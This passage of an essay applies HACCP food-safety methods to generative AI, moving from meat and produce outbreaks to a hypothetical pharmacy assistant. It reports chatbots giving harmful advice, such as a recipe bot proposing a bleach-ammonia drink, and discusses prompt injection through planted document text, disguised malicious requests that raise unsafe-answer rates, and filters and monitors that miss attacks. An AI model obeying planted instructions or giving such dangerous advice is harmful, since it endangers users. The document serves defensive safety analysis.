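According to FSIS's *Revision of the Notice of Suspension* (2024), the plant's hazard analysis rated *Listeria* as not reasonably likely to occur, on the grounds that sanitation controlled it. The plant therefore did not treat it as a hazard that needed a CCP. Because the rating depended on effective sanitation, every serious sanitation failure was also evidence against the hazard analysis.

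There was plenty of such evidence. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) lists nine dates between February and July 2024 on which inspectors found product residue on equipment before the day's production began. They also found black mould, flies in vats of pickling solution, and water dripping from a patched ceiling. Similar problems went back to at least 2019. Inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year to August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with ‘inadequate sanitation practices’* (2025). Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, quotes a 2022 government assessment in the blog post *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* The assessment had also listed faults at the plant but concluded that no follow-up visit was necessary. The plant had to restore sanitary conditions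 after each violation, but nobody acted on the pattern. FSIS has since promised its inspectors training and tools for recognising when repeated faults point to a failing system.

Testing did not reveal the problem either. FSIS took a product sample from the plant every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme. If 1% of packages had been contaminated, 12 samples a year would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one. During the outbreak, investigators took 81 samples in two days. All 20 product samples were negative, and the only positive sample came from a pallet jack, a trolley that workers used to move racks of meat. Eight production lines shared one open room, and workers moved between them without changing their gloves and aprons. FSIS found no written rules for such moves. Contamination could have spread this way without affecting the plant's cooking records.

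In a letter to Congress, the company's lawyers defended it by pointing out that the rules allowed Alternative 3, that FSIS knew the plant used it, and that by one estimate more than half the deli meat industry did the same (Hogan Lovells, 2024). FSIS had also reviewed a decade of data in 2015 and declared its approach successful. If the lawyers are right, the rule is partly to blame, because it let plants use sanitation in place of a control step. However, the rule also required the sanitation to work, and inspection records show that it often did not.

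The reforms have added a control and more checks. The plant reopened in February 2026 under Alternative 2, according to Boar's Head (2026). Federal inspectors have replaced the state inspectors who used to visit on FSIS's behalf (Henderson, 2026, *Boar's Head Reopens Production Facility Behind Fatal Listeriosis Outbreak*). From January 2027, FSIS will phase in four swabs of plant surfaces each time its inspectors sample ready-to-eat meat, though it has not published results from its pilot (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*). Swabs should be more informative than product samples because *Listeria* can live on a floor or a trolley for months, whereas a contaminated package soon leaves the building.

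### Raw produce and the missing kill step

In 2006, bagged spinach from California infected about 200 people with *E. coli* O157:H7 and killed at least three. Investigators traced the outbreak to a field near cattle pasture and found the same strain in cattle and wild pig droppings and in a nearby river. The processor had washed the leaves in chlorinated water, but such washing typically removes only 90% to 99% of bacteria. The chlorine's main use is to stop bacteria from spreading through the wash water. A 5D cook would kill 99.999% of them, but leaves sold for salad have to stay raw.

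William Sperber, an early practitioner of HACCP, made the best-known argument about foods like this. Pillsbury hired him in 1972 to carry out its first hazard analyses for consumer foods, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Advancing the Food Safety Agenda*. In *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table*, Sperber (2005) argues that the method's success in factories with a definitive CCP led people to expect the same all along the supply chain. But farms, lorries and shops mostly have no step that eliminates a hazard or reliably controls it. Their safety measures are useful, but nearly all are prerequisite programmes. Sperber therefore wanted people to speak of farm-to-table food safety instead of farm-to-table HACCP.

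This is partly a dispute about words, since Sperber does not object to clean irrigation water or refrigerated lorries. But it also matters in practice, because calling such measures CCPs suggests that a company can rely on them as it relies on an oven.

One reply is that a CCP need not eliminate a hazard. *Beyond HACCP* had argued three years earlier that HACCP can work at any link in the food chain, and that some CCPs destroy a hazard while others only reduce it or delay its growth. The Codex definition of a control measure also allows partial control. Partial controls can be combined. Three independent steps that each remove 90% of the bacteria leave one in a thousand alive, although it would take five such steps to match a 5D cook. But the steps may not be independent. A flood that carries manure onto a field can heavily contaminate the leaves, so that every later step starts with more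 bacteria, and it may also contaminate the water used for washing.

Dean Cliver, a food safety professor, thought this reply had ruined HACCP. Cliver writes in IFT's *HACCP Is Dead* that developers in the original space programme looked for a CCP that would prevent or eliminate each hazard, and excluded foods that had none. When regulators made HACCP compulsory, companies had to find a CCP for every hazard, and some did so by redefining the term to include steps that only reduced the hazard. Cliver proposed adding a real kill step by irradiating raw ground beef and poultry in their final packaging. The FDA approved irradiation for fresh spinach and iceberg lettuce in 2008, so salad could have a kill step too, but few companies use it. Cliver argues that fear of campaigners has kept both the meat industry and its regulators from promoting irradiation, which would make the lack of a CCP that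 Sperber described partly a matter of choice.

European Union law is closer to Sperber's position than to Cliver's. It requires food businesses to use HACCP-based procedures but exempts primary production, which includes farms. Sperber's argument shows that a plan made up of partial controls cannot give the assurance that pasteurisation does. Such a plan may still be useful, since Icelandic water utilities seem to have benefited from a HACCP-based method without a kill step.

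### Records without control: the Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America infected at least 714 people with *Salmonella*, and nine died. Proper roasting kills *Salmonella*, so the company had a kill step available, but it was unwilling to act on tests that showed contamination. FDA inspectors found that its plant in Blakely, Georgia, had shipped products after a positive *Salmonella* test about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. In some cases, staff had the product retested until a result came back negative. Prosecutors later proved that the company had also sent customers false certificates saying that shipments were free of pathogens. In 2015 a judge sentenced its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

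*Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (Moss and Martin, New York Times, 2009) reported that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation's Blakely plant "superior" in 2008. The auditor's expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. The Peanut Corporation paid for the audit, and its customer Kellogg relied on the result. Nestlé sent its own staff to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and both times refused to buy from them.

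US law did not require HACCP for peanuts, so this was not a failure of a compulsory HACCP plan. The case is still relevant because HACCP relies on the same kind of evidence. The company takes the readings and keeps the records, and outsiders mostly see what it has written down. A false certificate is worse than none because it persuades customers to drop their own checks.

Other firms have made people ill soon after passing an audit. In 2011, *Listeria* on cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado killed 33 people, shortly after an auditor had given the farm's packing house 96 points out of 100. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reviews a series of such outbreaks and argues that an audit shows only the conditions at the time it is done. These cases do not show that audits are worthless. Most suppliers pass, so most suppliers that cause outbreaks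 will have passed too, even if audits do some good.

The best experimental evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Food audits involve the same conflict of interest, though they differ in many other ways, partly because *Salmonella* is harder to measure than smoke.

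### The preventive controls reform of 2011

The peanut and spinach outbreaks helped persuade Congress to pass the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. The FDA issued its main rule for food factories in 2015. The rule keeps hazard analysis, monitoring, corrective action, verification and records. It changes how factories handle hazards that need control but have no natural CCP.

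Classic HACCP has only two categories, the CCP and the prerequisite programme, and the second receives much less scrutiny. The test under the 2015 rule is whether the hazard requires a "preventive control", which need not be at a CCP.

| Preventive control | Example | What the rule requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Roasting nuts at a set temperature for a set time | Limits where appropriate, monitoring, and validation |
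| Sanitation | Cleaning a slicer, or keeping raw nuts away from roasted ones | Monitoring and correction, plus swabs of the plant where bacteria from the surroundings are a significant hazard |
| Allergen | Separating products that contain milk, and checking labels | Monitoring and correction |
| Supply chain | Buying nuts that the supplier has already roasted | Approved suppliers, and checks such as audits, tests or reviews of their records |

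The rule does not require formal validation for the last three kinds. This is sensible, since no experiment can produce a cleaning standard equivalent to 155°F for 16 seconds. But it means a company can have a complete plan with much weaker evidence for some of its controls.

Several provisions respond to the failures above. When ready-to-eat food is exposed before packaging and gets no later treatment, the hazard analysis must consider bacteria from the processing plant. If a supplier controls a hazard that could kill, the buyer must normally have the supplier's site audited every year. The Act also gave the FDA power to order recalls and wider access to company records. The FDA wrote a separate rule for farms that covers water, manure and workers' hygiene but does not require a HACCP plan, much as Sperber would have advised.

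ISO 22000, an international standard, had already introduced a middle category in 2005. Its "operational prerequisite programmes" cover significant hazards that a company controls without a CCP. Petfood Industry's *HACCP* (2015) credits the standard with addressing the same weakness. Codex followed in 2020 by recognising that some hygiene practices need greater attention than others.

The FDA's rule does not cover meat plants that FSIS inspects, so Boar's Head was still working under the older system in 2024. It is uncertain whether the newer rule would have prevented the outbreak. The rule would have made it harder to argue that sanitation made *Listeria* unlikely, since the plan would have had to include that sanitation. But FSIS already required plants using Alternative 3 to test surfaces that touch food, and the Jarratt plant had a written sanitation plan and daily inspection.

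The reformed system still depends on someone thinking of the hazard. In 2025, powdered infant formula from the company ByHeart caused an outbreak of infant botulism, with 28 confirmed and 20 probable cases but no deaths (Bhowmik, 2026). Investigators found the bacterium in a powdered milk ingredient, and Food Safety Magazine reports that they identified no other factor that could explain the outbreak. Yet *A few important points to make* (2025) records that the leading international commission on food microbiology did not recommend routine testing of milk products for the bacterium's spores. A buyer following that advice would have had little reason to ask its milk supplier for such tests.

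### Is the method at fault, or its application?

Defenders can say that in nearly every case somebody broke HACCP's own rules. A HACCP plan rests on prerequisite programmes, and the Jarratt plant's sanitation was poor. The principles require evidence for the hazard analysis, and FSIS cited the plant for lacking it. The Peanut Corporation's managers had the right information and chose to ship, which no safety method can prevent by itself. Defenders also worry about more testing, the usual response to a failure. A columnist in Food Engineering complained that the industry was forgetting why HACCP had replaced testing, and the monthly samples at Jarratt illustrate the reason.

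Critics answer that, under this defence, no outbreak could ever count against HACCP. New Food describes the official approach as assuming that good hygiene plus HACCP equals safe food, so a company whose food is not safe enough must strengthen its hygiene and HACCP. Critics also argue that people misuse HACCP in predictable ways because it rewards companies for having few CCPs and directs the most careful thought to the steps that are easiest to measure. Petfood Industry observes that CCPs could have prevented few of the recent major incidents at HACCP-certified plants, and that companies make hundreds of equally important decisions, on matters such as pest control and hand washing, without any comparable tool. These incidents are a biased sample, however, because those that CCPs did prevent never made the news.

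The critics seem right that the two-category design was flawed, since US regulators, ISO and Codex all added a category between CCPs and ordinary hygiene. Better training and enforcement would have been enough if poor application had been the only problem. The defenders seem right about fraud, but a method that relies on self-reported readings needs outside checks, and HACCP's verification principle lets the company do most of the checking itself. Sperber's case is different because a team can apply HACCP correctly to raw spinach and still find no step that makes it safe.

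These failures also show that premise 2 needs to be stricter. A decisive step is not enough if the hazard can return after it, so the conditions must include either a protected path from that step to the user or another control further along. Anyone adapting HACCP for another field would do better to start from the 2011 version, which allows for important controls that have no clear numerical limit.

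## What counts as a hazard in generated output

The hazards in a HACCP plan are biological, chemical or physical agents in food, so the definition does not cover generated text. A team adapting the method could extend the definition to harmful content in an answer, or take a definition from another kind of safety engineering. The choice determines where the team looks for problems.

### Three meanings of hazard

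If the pharmacy's AI assistant tells the parent of a four-year-old to give the adult dose of paracetamol, the hazard in HACCP terms is the wrong dose in the answer. The team would ask how it got there and which later step could remove it.

An FMEA team would start with the application's parts and ask how each could fail. It might find that the search software sometimes attaches the adult leaflet when the question is about a child. Engineers usually call this a failure mode, and the wrong dose is one of its effects.

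The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and feedback among the people and machines that control a system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her definition of a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if the surrounding circumstances are bad enough. Here the hazardous state might be that a parent is relying on a dose although nobody has established the child's age, even if the assistant happens to give the right dose.

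Leveson also argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's examples include a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver when Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry in that position, so the crash could happen without any part breaking. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

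FMEA is awkward to apply to foundation models for a similar reason. When a model outputs a made-up dose, nothing has broken, and the model is working the same way as when it outputs the correct one. An FMEA team can still call the wrong answer a failure, but then "failure" means something close to what HACCP calls a hazard.

The STPA meaning of "hazard" is the broadest because it includes the reader and the pharmacist as well as the software. But nobody can tell from an answer's text whether a parent is relying on it. The HACCP meaning is narrower and more practical, because software can check an answer for a wrong dose before anyone sees it. It works less well when the harm depends on more than the text.

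### Four test cases

The table gives four ways in which the pharmacy's assistant could contribute to an injury.

| Case | What happens | Nearest parallel in food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose | The leaflet allows two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day, and the answer says eight times | *Salmonella* in a patty |
| Omission | The answer gives the right dose but leaves out the warning about cold remedies that also contain paracetamol | A label that does not mention soy |
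| True statement, wrong reader | The answer correctly gives the adult dose of ibuprofen to a customer who is eight months pregnant and has not said so | Peanuts served to someone with an allergy |
| Planted instruction | Someone has added text to a retrieved document that makes the model recommend an unsafe dose | Deliberate tampering |

The wrong dose is most like a contaminant because it is present in the answer and endangers almost anyone who follows the advice. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* describes a similar case, in which a chatbot called a dangerous mushroom "edible but rare" and suggested sautéing it in butter.

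A laboratory can identify *Salmonella* without knowing anything about the recipe, but a checker can't tell that the words "eight times a day" are a hazard without comparing them with the leaflet for the right medicine. Finding this kind of hazard therefore requires a trusted reference. The pharmacy's assistant has one in its leaflets, while a general chatbot usually does not, which supports premise 3.

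An omission is harder to treat as a contaminant because there is nothing in the answer to find. Food companies have a similar problem with undeclared allergens. FSANZ's *Safe food for life*, a page from the food standards agency for Australia and New Zealand, lists recalls for undeclared soy and gluten. But a laboratory could detect the soy in the flour. The warning about cold remedies is missing from the answer, as is most of the rest of the leaflet, usually for good reason.

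A team can check for omissions if it decides in advance what certain answers must contain. For example, it might require every answer that gives a dose of paracetamol to include a warning about other products that contain it. Software or a pharmacist can then look for the warning, much as a worker on a packing line can look for the right allergen label. This is feasible for a few hundred leaflets, but it won't catch a missing warning that nobody thought to require.

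Checking the true statement against the dose in the leaflet would reveal nothing wrong, because the danger depends on who is reading. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions a real case of this kind, in which a chatbot helpline advised people with eating disorders to diet. Similar advice might have been harmless, or even useful, to other people.

Diet seems to be a difficult subject more generally. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, experts rated four language models' answers to questions from people with chronic kidney disease. All four models scored lower for accuracy and safety on nutrition than on medicines or diagnosis. One plausible reason is that ordinary healthy eating advice, such as eating plenty of fruit, can be wrong for someone whose kidneys do not clear potassium well.

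HACCP partly addresses this by having the team describe who will eat the food. Under Codex guidance, a company making food for a vulnerable group may need stricter controls or more frequent monitoring. The pharmacy could similarly limit its assistant to healthy adults and have it refer everyone else to a pharmacist. But the assistant may have only what the customer has typed, whereas a hospital kitchen has a diet sheet for each patient.

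The builder can have the application ask about pregnancy before it gives a dose, or include the pregnancy warning in every answer. If the warning is compulsory, the hazard is no longer an unknown reader but a missing warning, which the application can check for. Food labels deal with allergies in the same way. This works only for a limited number of warnings, because customers are probably using the assistant to avoid reading the whole leaflet.

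A workable definition of a hazard in generated output is a statement, or the omission of a needed one, that could harm an expected reader who relies on the answer. This definition keeps the hazard in the product, as HACCP requires, but also takes the reader into account. It covers the first three cases in the table.

### Accidental and deliberate contamination

The planted instruction is different because it would not hurt a person who read it. It becomes dangerous when the model treats it as a command. Under the definition above, the instruction is a source of hazards, and the resulting unsafe dose is the hazard.

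Codex defines a contaminant as something "not intentionally added" to food, but its definition of a hazard does not mention intent, so poison that someone put in a vat on purpose would still be a hazard. In practice, the food industry handles tampering separately, as food defence. The FDA's 2016 rule on deliberate contamination is separate from its preventive controls rule and requires companies to look for the places where an attacker could do the most damage.

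One reason for the separation is that an ordinary hazard analysis relies on past frequency. *Salmonella* turns up in raw chicken at a rate that changes slowly, so a company can plan around it. Past frequency is much less useful for predicting deliberate tampering, because a plant with no history of tampering may not have attracted an attacker yet.

Attackers, unlike bacteria, can also deliberately adapt to the controls. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers were found to be adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide that they had diluted their milk. The usual test for protein measures nitrogen, which melamine contains in large amounts, so the adulterated milk passed. About 300,000 infants fell ill and six died.

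Combining several partial controls also protects less against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker who finds one planted text that passes every check can keep reusing it.

The two kinds of plan still overlap, because cooking kills *Salmonella* whether it came from the cow or was added deliberately. Similarly, a check that compares every dose with the leaflet may stop an unsafe dose that came from a planted instruction. It makes sense for the HACCP plan to cover the unsafe dose and for a separate security plan to cover who can edit the documents and how the application treats text from outside.

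### The Pak'nSave recipe generator

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched Savey Meal-bot, a web tool that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn leftovers into recipes. Users typed in at least three ingredients. They could also save and share a recipe, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023).

That August, Liam Hehir, a political commentator, asked it what he could make with water, bleach and ammonia. It suggested an "aromatic water mix" and recommended serving it chilled as a refreshing drink, without warning of toxic gas. Other people then tried their own ingredients. According to The Guardian's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023), the results included a bleach mocktail and sandwiches made with ant poison and glue.

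The drink would create toxic chloramine gases, not chlorine gas as press reports said. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains that mixing bleach with ammonia produces chloramines, while mixing it with an acid produces chlorine. Chloramines can also cause serious lung injury, so the recipe is still dangerous.

The company said that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately. It pointed to its terms, which required users to be over 18, and a notice on the site warned that no human reviewed the recipes and that they might not be suitable for consumption. This defence has some merit, since Hehir knew what bleach was and was testing the tool. But under Codex, food companies should consider known unintended uses as well as intended ones. Its example is a soup mix that people are meant to cook but often stir uncooked into a dip. A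 team that asked what people might type into an empty box could have thought of cleaning products before the launch. After August 2023, no builder of a recipe tool had an excuse for overlooking them. The sharing feature also let recipes reach people who had not chosen the ingredients.

The three meanings of hazard lead to different diagnoses. In HACCP terms, the hazard was a recipe that presented a toxic mixture as a drink. The bleach came in with the user's input, like *Salmonella* on raw beef, and the model call made the hazard worse by adding cheerful serving advice.

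An FMEA team would have had trouble naming the component that failed. The model followed the instruction to combine the ingredients, and the application seems to have had no effective check on them. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes* reports that ChatGPT, which also ran on GPT-3.5, refused to give a recipe for the same three ingredients. A single refusal is weak evidence because answers vary from call to call, but it suggests that the surrounding application made a difference.

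In STPA terms, the hazardous state was that people could receive cooking instructions for things that are not food. The company removed that state by replacing the free-text box with a fixed list of ingredients. The list included neither ammonia nor human flesh, which another user had entered. This was a good fix for poisons, but it would not have prevented a recipe that undercooked chicken, because chicken belongs on the list.

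### A benchmark for food-safety requests

*Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FoodGuardBench, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for food safety. The researchers took 356 rules from FDA guidance, such as keeping raw meat away from ready-to-eat food, and had a language model write questions from people who wanted to break the rules to cause harm. After filtering, 2,124 malicious questions remained, over half of them about contamination. The researchers inspected 100 random questions in each category, and more than 90% passed. Because the questions are malicious, the benchmark doesn't measure how often models give bad advice about chicken to people who mean no harm.

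Twelve models answered the questions, and another model graded the answers. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave the questioner even partly valid help. When the questions were in plain language, the models gave unsafe answers 11.62% of the time on average, with rates from 4.24% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite to 35.64% for Mistral-Small-2603.

Luo and colleagues then disguised the questions in eight ways, which raised the average to 25.51%. The average was 60.59% when they counted only the disguise that worked best on each model. Deliberate misuse needs its own analysis because the 25.51% figure describes someone who picks a disguise at random, while a determined attacker would keep the one that works.

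Disguised questions about temperature control got the most unsafe answers, at 29.75%, and this was the worst category for all twelve models. The other four categories were all close to 25%. The result shows that models were more willing to help someone who wanted to get the temperature wrong. It doesn't show that they are bad at giving the temperatures needed to cook chicken safely.

The benchmark therefore measures how often models help people with bad intentions, not how often they make errors in answering ordinary questions, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The safety filter they trained on the benchmark has the same limitation. It correctly classified 97.64% of requests in a test with types of disguise that were not in its training data. But it checks only requests, so it would pass an innocent question about leftover rice without checking the answer.

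Other studies have used ordinary questions. Demirsoy and Dikici (2026), in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, put common questions about food poisoning to Google and three chatbots. Experts scored the answers for information quality, but a clear, well-sourced answer could score well overall and still contain one dangerous temperature. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* has a design closer to what a HACCP team needs because it rated safety separately. Five raters with clinical nutrition training scored the safety of all 290 answers that five chatbots gave to 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets.

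Even a test that asks about health directly may not give the error rate users would encounter. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a February 2025 audit of five chatbots. The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the error rates are probably higher than neutral questions would produce, as AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) points out. The models tested are also nearly two years old.

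### Judging significance without outbreak data

To decide whether a hazard is significant, a team has to judge how likely it is to occur without controls. Food teams can draw on recalls, surveys and decades of illness records. *Enhancing Food Safety in Supply Chains* (Tzachor, 2024) cites estimates of about 96 million *Campylobacter* infections a year worldwide, of which roughly one in 4,500 is fatal. *Listeria* infections are far less common, but about 22% of them are fatal. A team can therefore include *Campylobacter* mainly because it is common and *Listeria* mainly because it is deadly.

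Nobody publishes comparable figures for wrong doses in chatbot answers. The closest substitutes are incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects news reports of harm involving AI. According to TIME, the number of incidents in it rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD runs a similar monitor, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes.

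These incident counts are a poor guide to likelihood. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that they combine how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. A HACCP team needs the last of these. Self-driving cars are an exception because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven, as Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* notes.

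That exception also makes it possible to test the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to estimate when incidents with self-driving cars were entering new phases, such as rapid growth, and compared the results with reports that companies must file in California. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the database cannot track trends for self-driving cars, which get a lot of press coverage, it is unlikely to do so for bad answers about cold remedies. The paper also warns that media reports over-represent high-profile cases and miss many minor ones.

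Companies could supply better data, but they have a reason not to. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written record of harm may be used as evidence against it in court. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reporting to authorities only for the most serious or safety-critical cases.

The databases are more useful earlier, when the team is listing possible hazards, because one report is enough to show that something can happen. The Pak'nSave entry, for example, rests on a single news article. A team should not rely on the database's own categories for this search. The AI Incident Database entry *AI Meal Planner Suggests Hazardous Chlorine Gas Recipe* has a human note classifying the case as misuse, but automatic labels classifying it as unintentional and as false or misleading information.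 Another version of the entry puts it under lack of capability or robustness. Someone searching only for misinformation or only for misuse could miss it.

A builder has to rely mostly on its own evidence to judge likelihood, but it has some advantages over a regulator, such as knowing how many answers its application has given. For example, Pak'nSave had counted about 88,300 recipes by the time it retired the tool in March 2025. But dividing the handful of notorious recipes by that number would not give a useful rate, because people had been trying to produce them and nobody is known to have checked the rest.

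The builder can do better by having experts grade a random sample. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, and pharmacists grade 1,000 of them and find none dangerous. By the formula used earlier for chocolate bars, a sample of that size would contain no dangerous answers 5% of the time even if 0.3% of all answers were dangerous. So the result is compatible with about 300 dangerous answers a month. To rule out more than one a month with the same confidence, the pharmacists would have to grade about 300,000 answers and find none dangerous.

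The builder can also run the model before release with its checks turned off to measure how often hazards arise without control, which the definition of a significant hazard refers to. This is much easier than in food, where a company cannot serve undercooked patties to measure how often people fall ill. Complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", can add cases after release.

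None of this shows how often customers act on a bad answer. That gap may matter less than it seems, because there is already good medical evidence on what happens to people who take too much paracetamol. The beef patty plan included *E. coli* O157:H7 because it is deadly, even though it is rare. For the same reason, the pharmacy should treat a dangerous overdose as a significant hazard unless it has strong evidence that the model almost never suggests one, which would take more than a sample of 1,000 answers without one.

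Less severe hazards need more judgement, and a team that calls everything significant will have a plan too large to follow. It can leave some out if it records the reason and what evidence would change its mind. Boar's Head kept its low rating for *Listeria* despite repeated sanitation failures. If the pharmacy leaves out a hazard because it expects customers to read the leaflet, a few complaints from customers who didn't should be enough to make the team reconsider.

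## Critical control points in a narrow application

Once the pharmacy's team has listed a dangerous overdose as a significant hazard, it has to find a step in the application where it can control that hazard. Codex Alimentarius added a new decision tree for this choice in 2022. The team takes one hazard at a time, follows the flow diagram, and answers up to four questions at each step:

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? If so, the step is not a CCP.
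2. Do specific control measures for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the step is not a CCP, and the team looks at later steps.
3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the CCP.
4. Can this step do so itself? If so, it is a CCP. If not, the team has to modify the step, the process or the product, and then start again with a new hazard analysis.

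The third question keeps plans short. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, gives the example of a ground beef plant that checks for metal fragments by eye, with a magnet after the grinder, and with a detector after packaging. Of these three checks, the tree identifies only the final detector as a CCP. However, when two steps control a hazard only in combination, both are CCPs. The tree is an aid to judgement, and an older version, FDA's *Critical Control Point Decision Tree* (2021), warns users not to rely on it exclusively.

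### The tree applied to a wrong dose

The table applies the questions to the seven parts of the pharmacy's assistant, with a wrong dose as the hazard.

| Step | Control for a wrong dose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User input | None, because no answer exists yet | Not a CCP |
| Instructions | Tell the model to answer only from the leaflet | Not a CCP if a later check is good enough |
| Retrieved documents | Search only the leaflet for the right medicine and age group | Possibly a CCP |
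| Model call | Restrict the form of the answer | Not a CCP if a later check is good enough |
| Checks | Compare the dose with the leaflet | A CCP if it catches enough wrong doses |
| Display | Withhold any answer that failed the check | Part of the same control as the check |
| Human use | None that the builder can enforce | Not a CCP |

Retrieval is a candidate critical control point because a later check may depend on it. If the search attaches the wrong leaflet, a check against that leaflet will pass the wrong dose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a study of monitors that approve an AI agent's work, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitor relied on a shared source of evidence.

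The result is different for the pregnant customer who asks about ibuprofen. No later step can reveal the pregnancy, so a required question at the first step becomes a candidate critical control point.

Most of the results depend on whether the check reduces wrong doses to "an acceptable level". A food company can often take that level from regulations or published experiments, but the pharmacy would have to choose its own level and then find out whether its check achieves it.

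### Is any step a kill step?

Every patty gets the same heat whether or not it is contaminated, so cooking does not depend on detecting bacteria. A check on generated text has to detect each error, and any error it misses reaches the customer. In this respect, the check is more like the metal detector than the oven. It also produces false alarms, which an oven does not.

Another advantage of heat is that its effect increases predictably with time. If one minute at a given temperature kills 90% of the bacteria, two minutes kill about 99%, because the survivors are roughly as vulnerable as the ones that died. Running the same check twice achieves much less, because an error that passed once is often of a kind the check cannot detect.

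In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes to test whether a language model would score the incomplete notes lower than the complete ones. The model scored both versions against the transcript of the consultation. Guessing would give the incomplete note the lower score 50% of the time, counting ties as half. Their best design did so 58.5% of the time when it scored each note once, and 63.4% when it combined eight scores.

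The closest thing to a kill step is to stop the model from writing the dose. The model could identify the medicine and the customer's age group, and ordinary code could then look up the dose and insert a sentence that a pharmacist has approved. The model could not then invent "eight times a day" in that sentence, whatever the customer asks. Strictly, this prevents the hazard rather than eliminating it, but a critical control point can do either.

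### Controls that exclude an outcome by design

Looking up the dose is a control by design because it makes a particular bad output impossible. A control by detection is meant to catch the bad output after the model produces it. Food production has both kinds. UF/IFAS explain that the starter culture in cheddar cheese produces lactic acid, which stops *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing. The plant therefore does not have to find the bacterium.

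A narrow application can use at least three controls of this sort. With **fixed answers**, the model only chooses which approved text to show. With a **restricted output format**, software stops the model from writing anything that would break a set pattern. For example, a field that accepts only the numbers one to four would exclude "eight times a day". It would still allow "four" for a medicine with a limit of three a day, because the format doesn't check whether the number is correct.

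The third is a **short list of permitted actions**. If the assistant can search leaflets and call a pharmacist but has no permission to place orders, no planted instruction can make it order anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates the value of restricting permissions with a simulation of requests for documents that the user has no right to see. The model's own refusals and the input and output filters stop none of them, while access control on the documents stops 98%. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because an ordinary-looking answer contains nothing a filter could use to determine who was entitled to it.

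Controls by design can also fail. If the model mistakes one medicine for another, the code will insert the dose for the wrong medicine. But the possible dose sentences now form a list that someone can check in full, which nobody could do for everything a model might write. With 300 leaflets and four age groups, there would be 1,200 sentences, and a pharmacist could read all of them before launch.

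### What filters and source checks miss

When the model writes freely, the builder depends on checks to detect bad output. Several 2026 tests of these checks report both the share of bad items missed and the false alarms.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a curated set of policy violations and on instructions that attackers had planted for AI agents. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a source check, which compares each claim in an answer with the retrieved documents. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of finding omissions in clinical notes. They also cite an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages.

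| Check | What it looked for | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | Curated policy violations | 15% | 9% of acceptable items |
| Llama Guard 3 (same source) | Planted instructions | 46% | 10% of acceptable items |
| Source check (*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) | Unsupported claims | 14% | 60% of the claims it flagged |
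| One-call omission check (Fox and colleagues) | Facts missing from a note | 63% | 6% of complete notes |
| Fact-by-fact omission check (same source) | Facts missing from a note | 75% | 3% of complete notes |
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Planted errors and omissions | About 67–75% | Not given |

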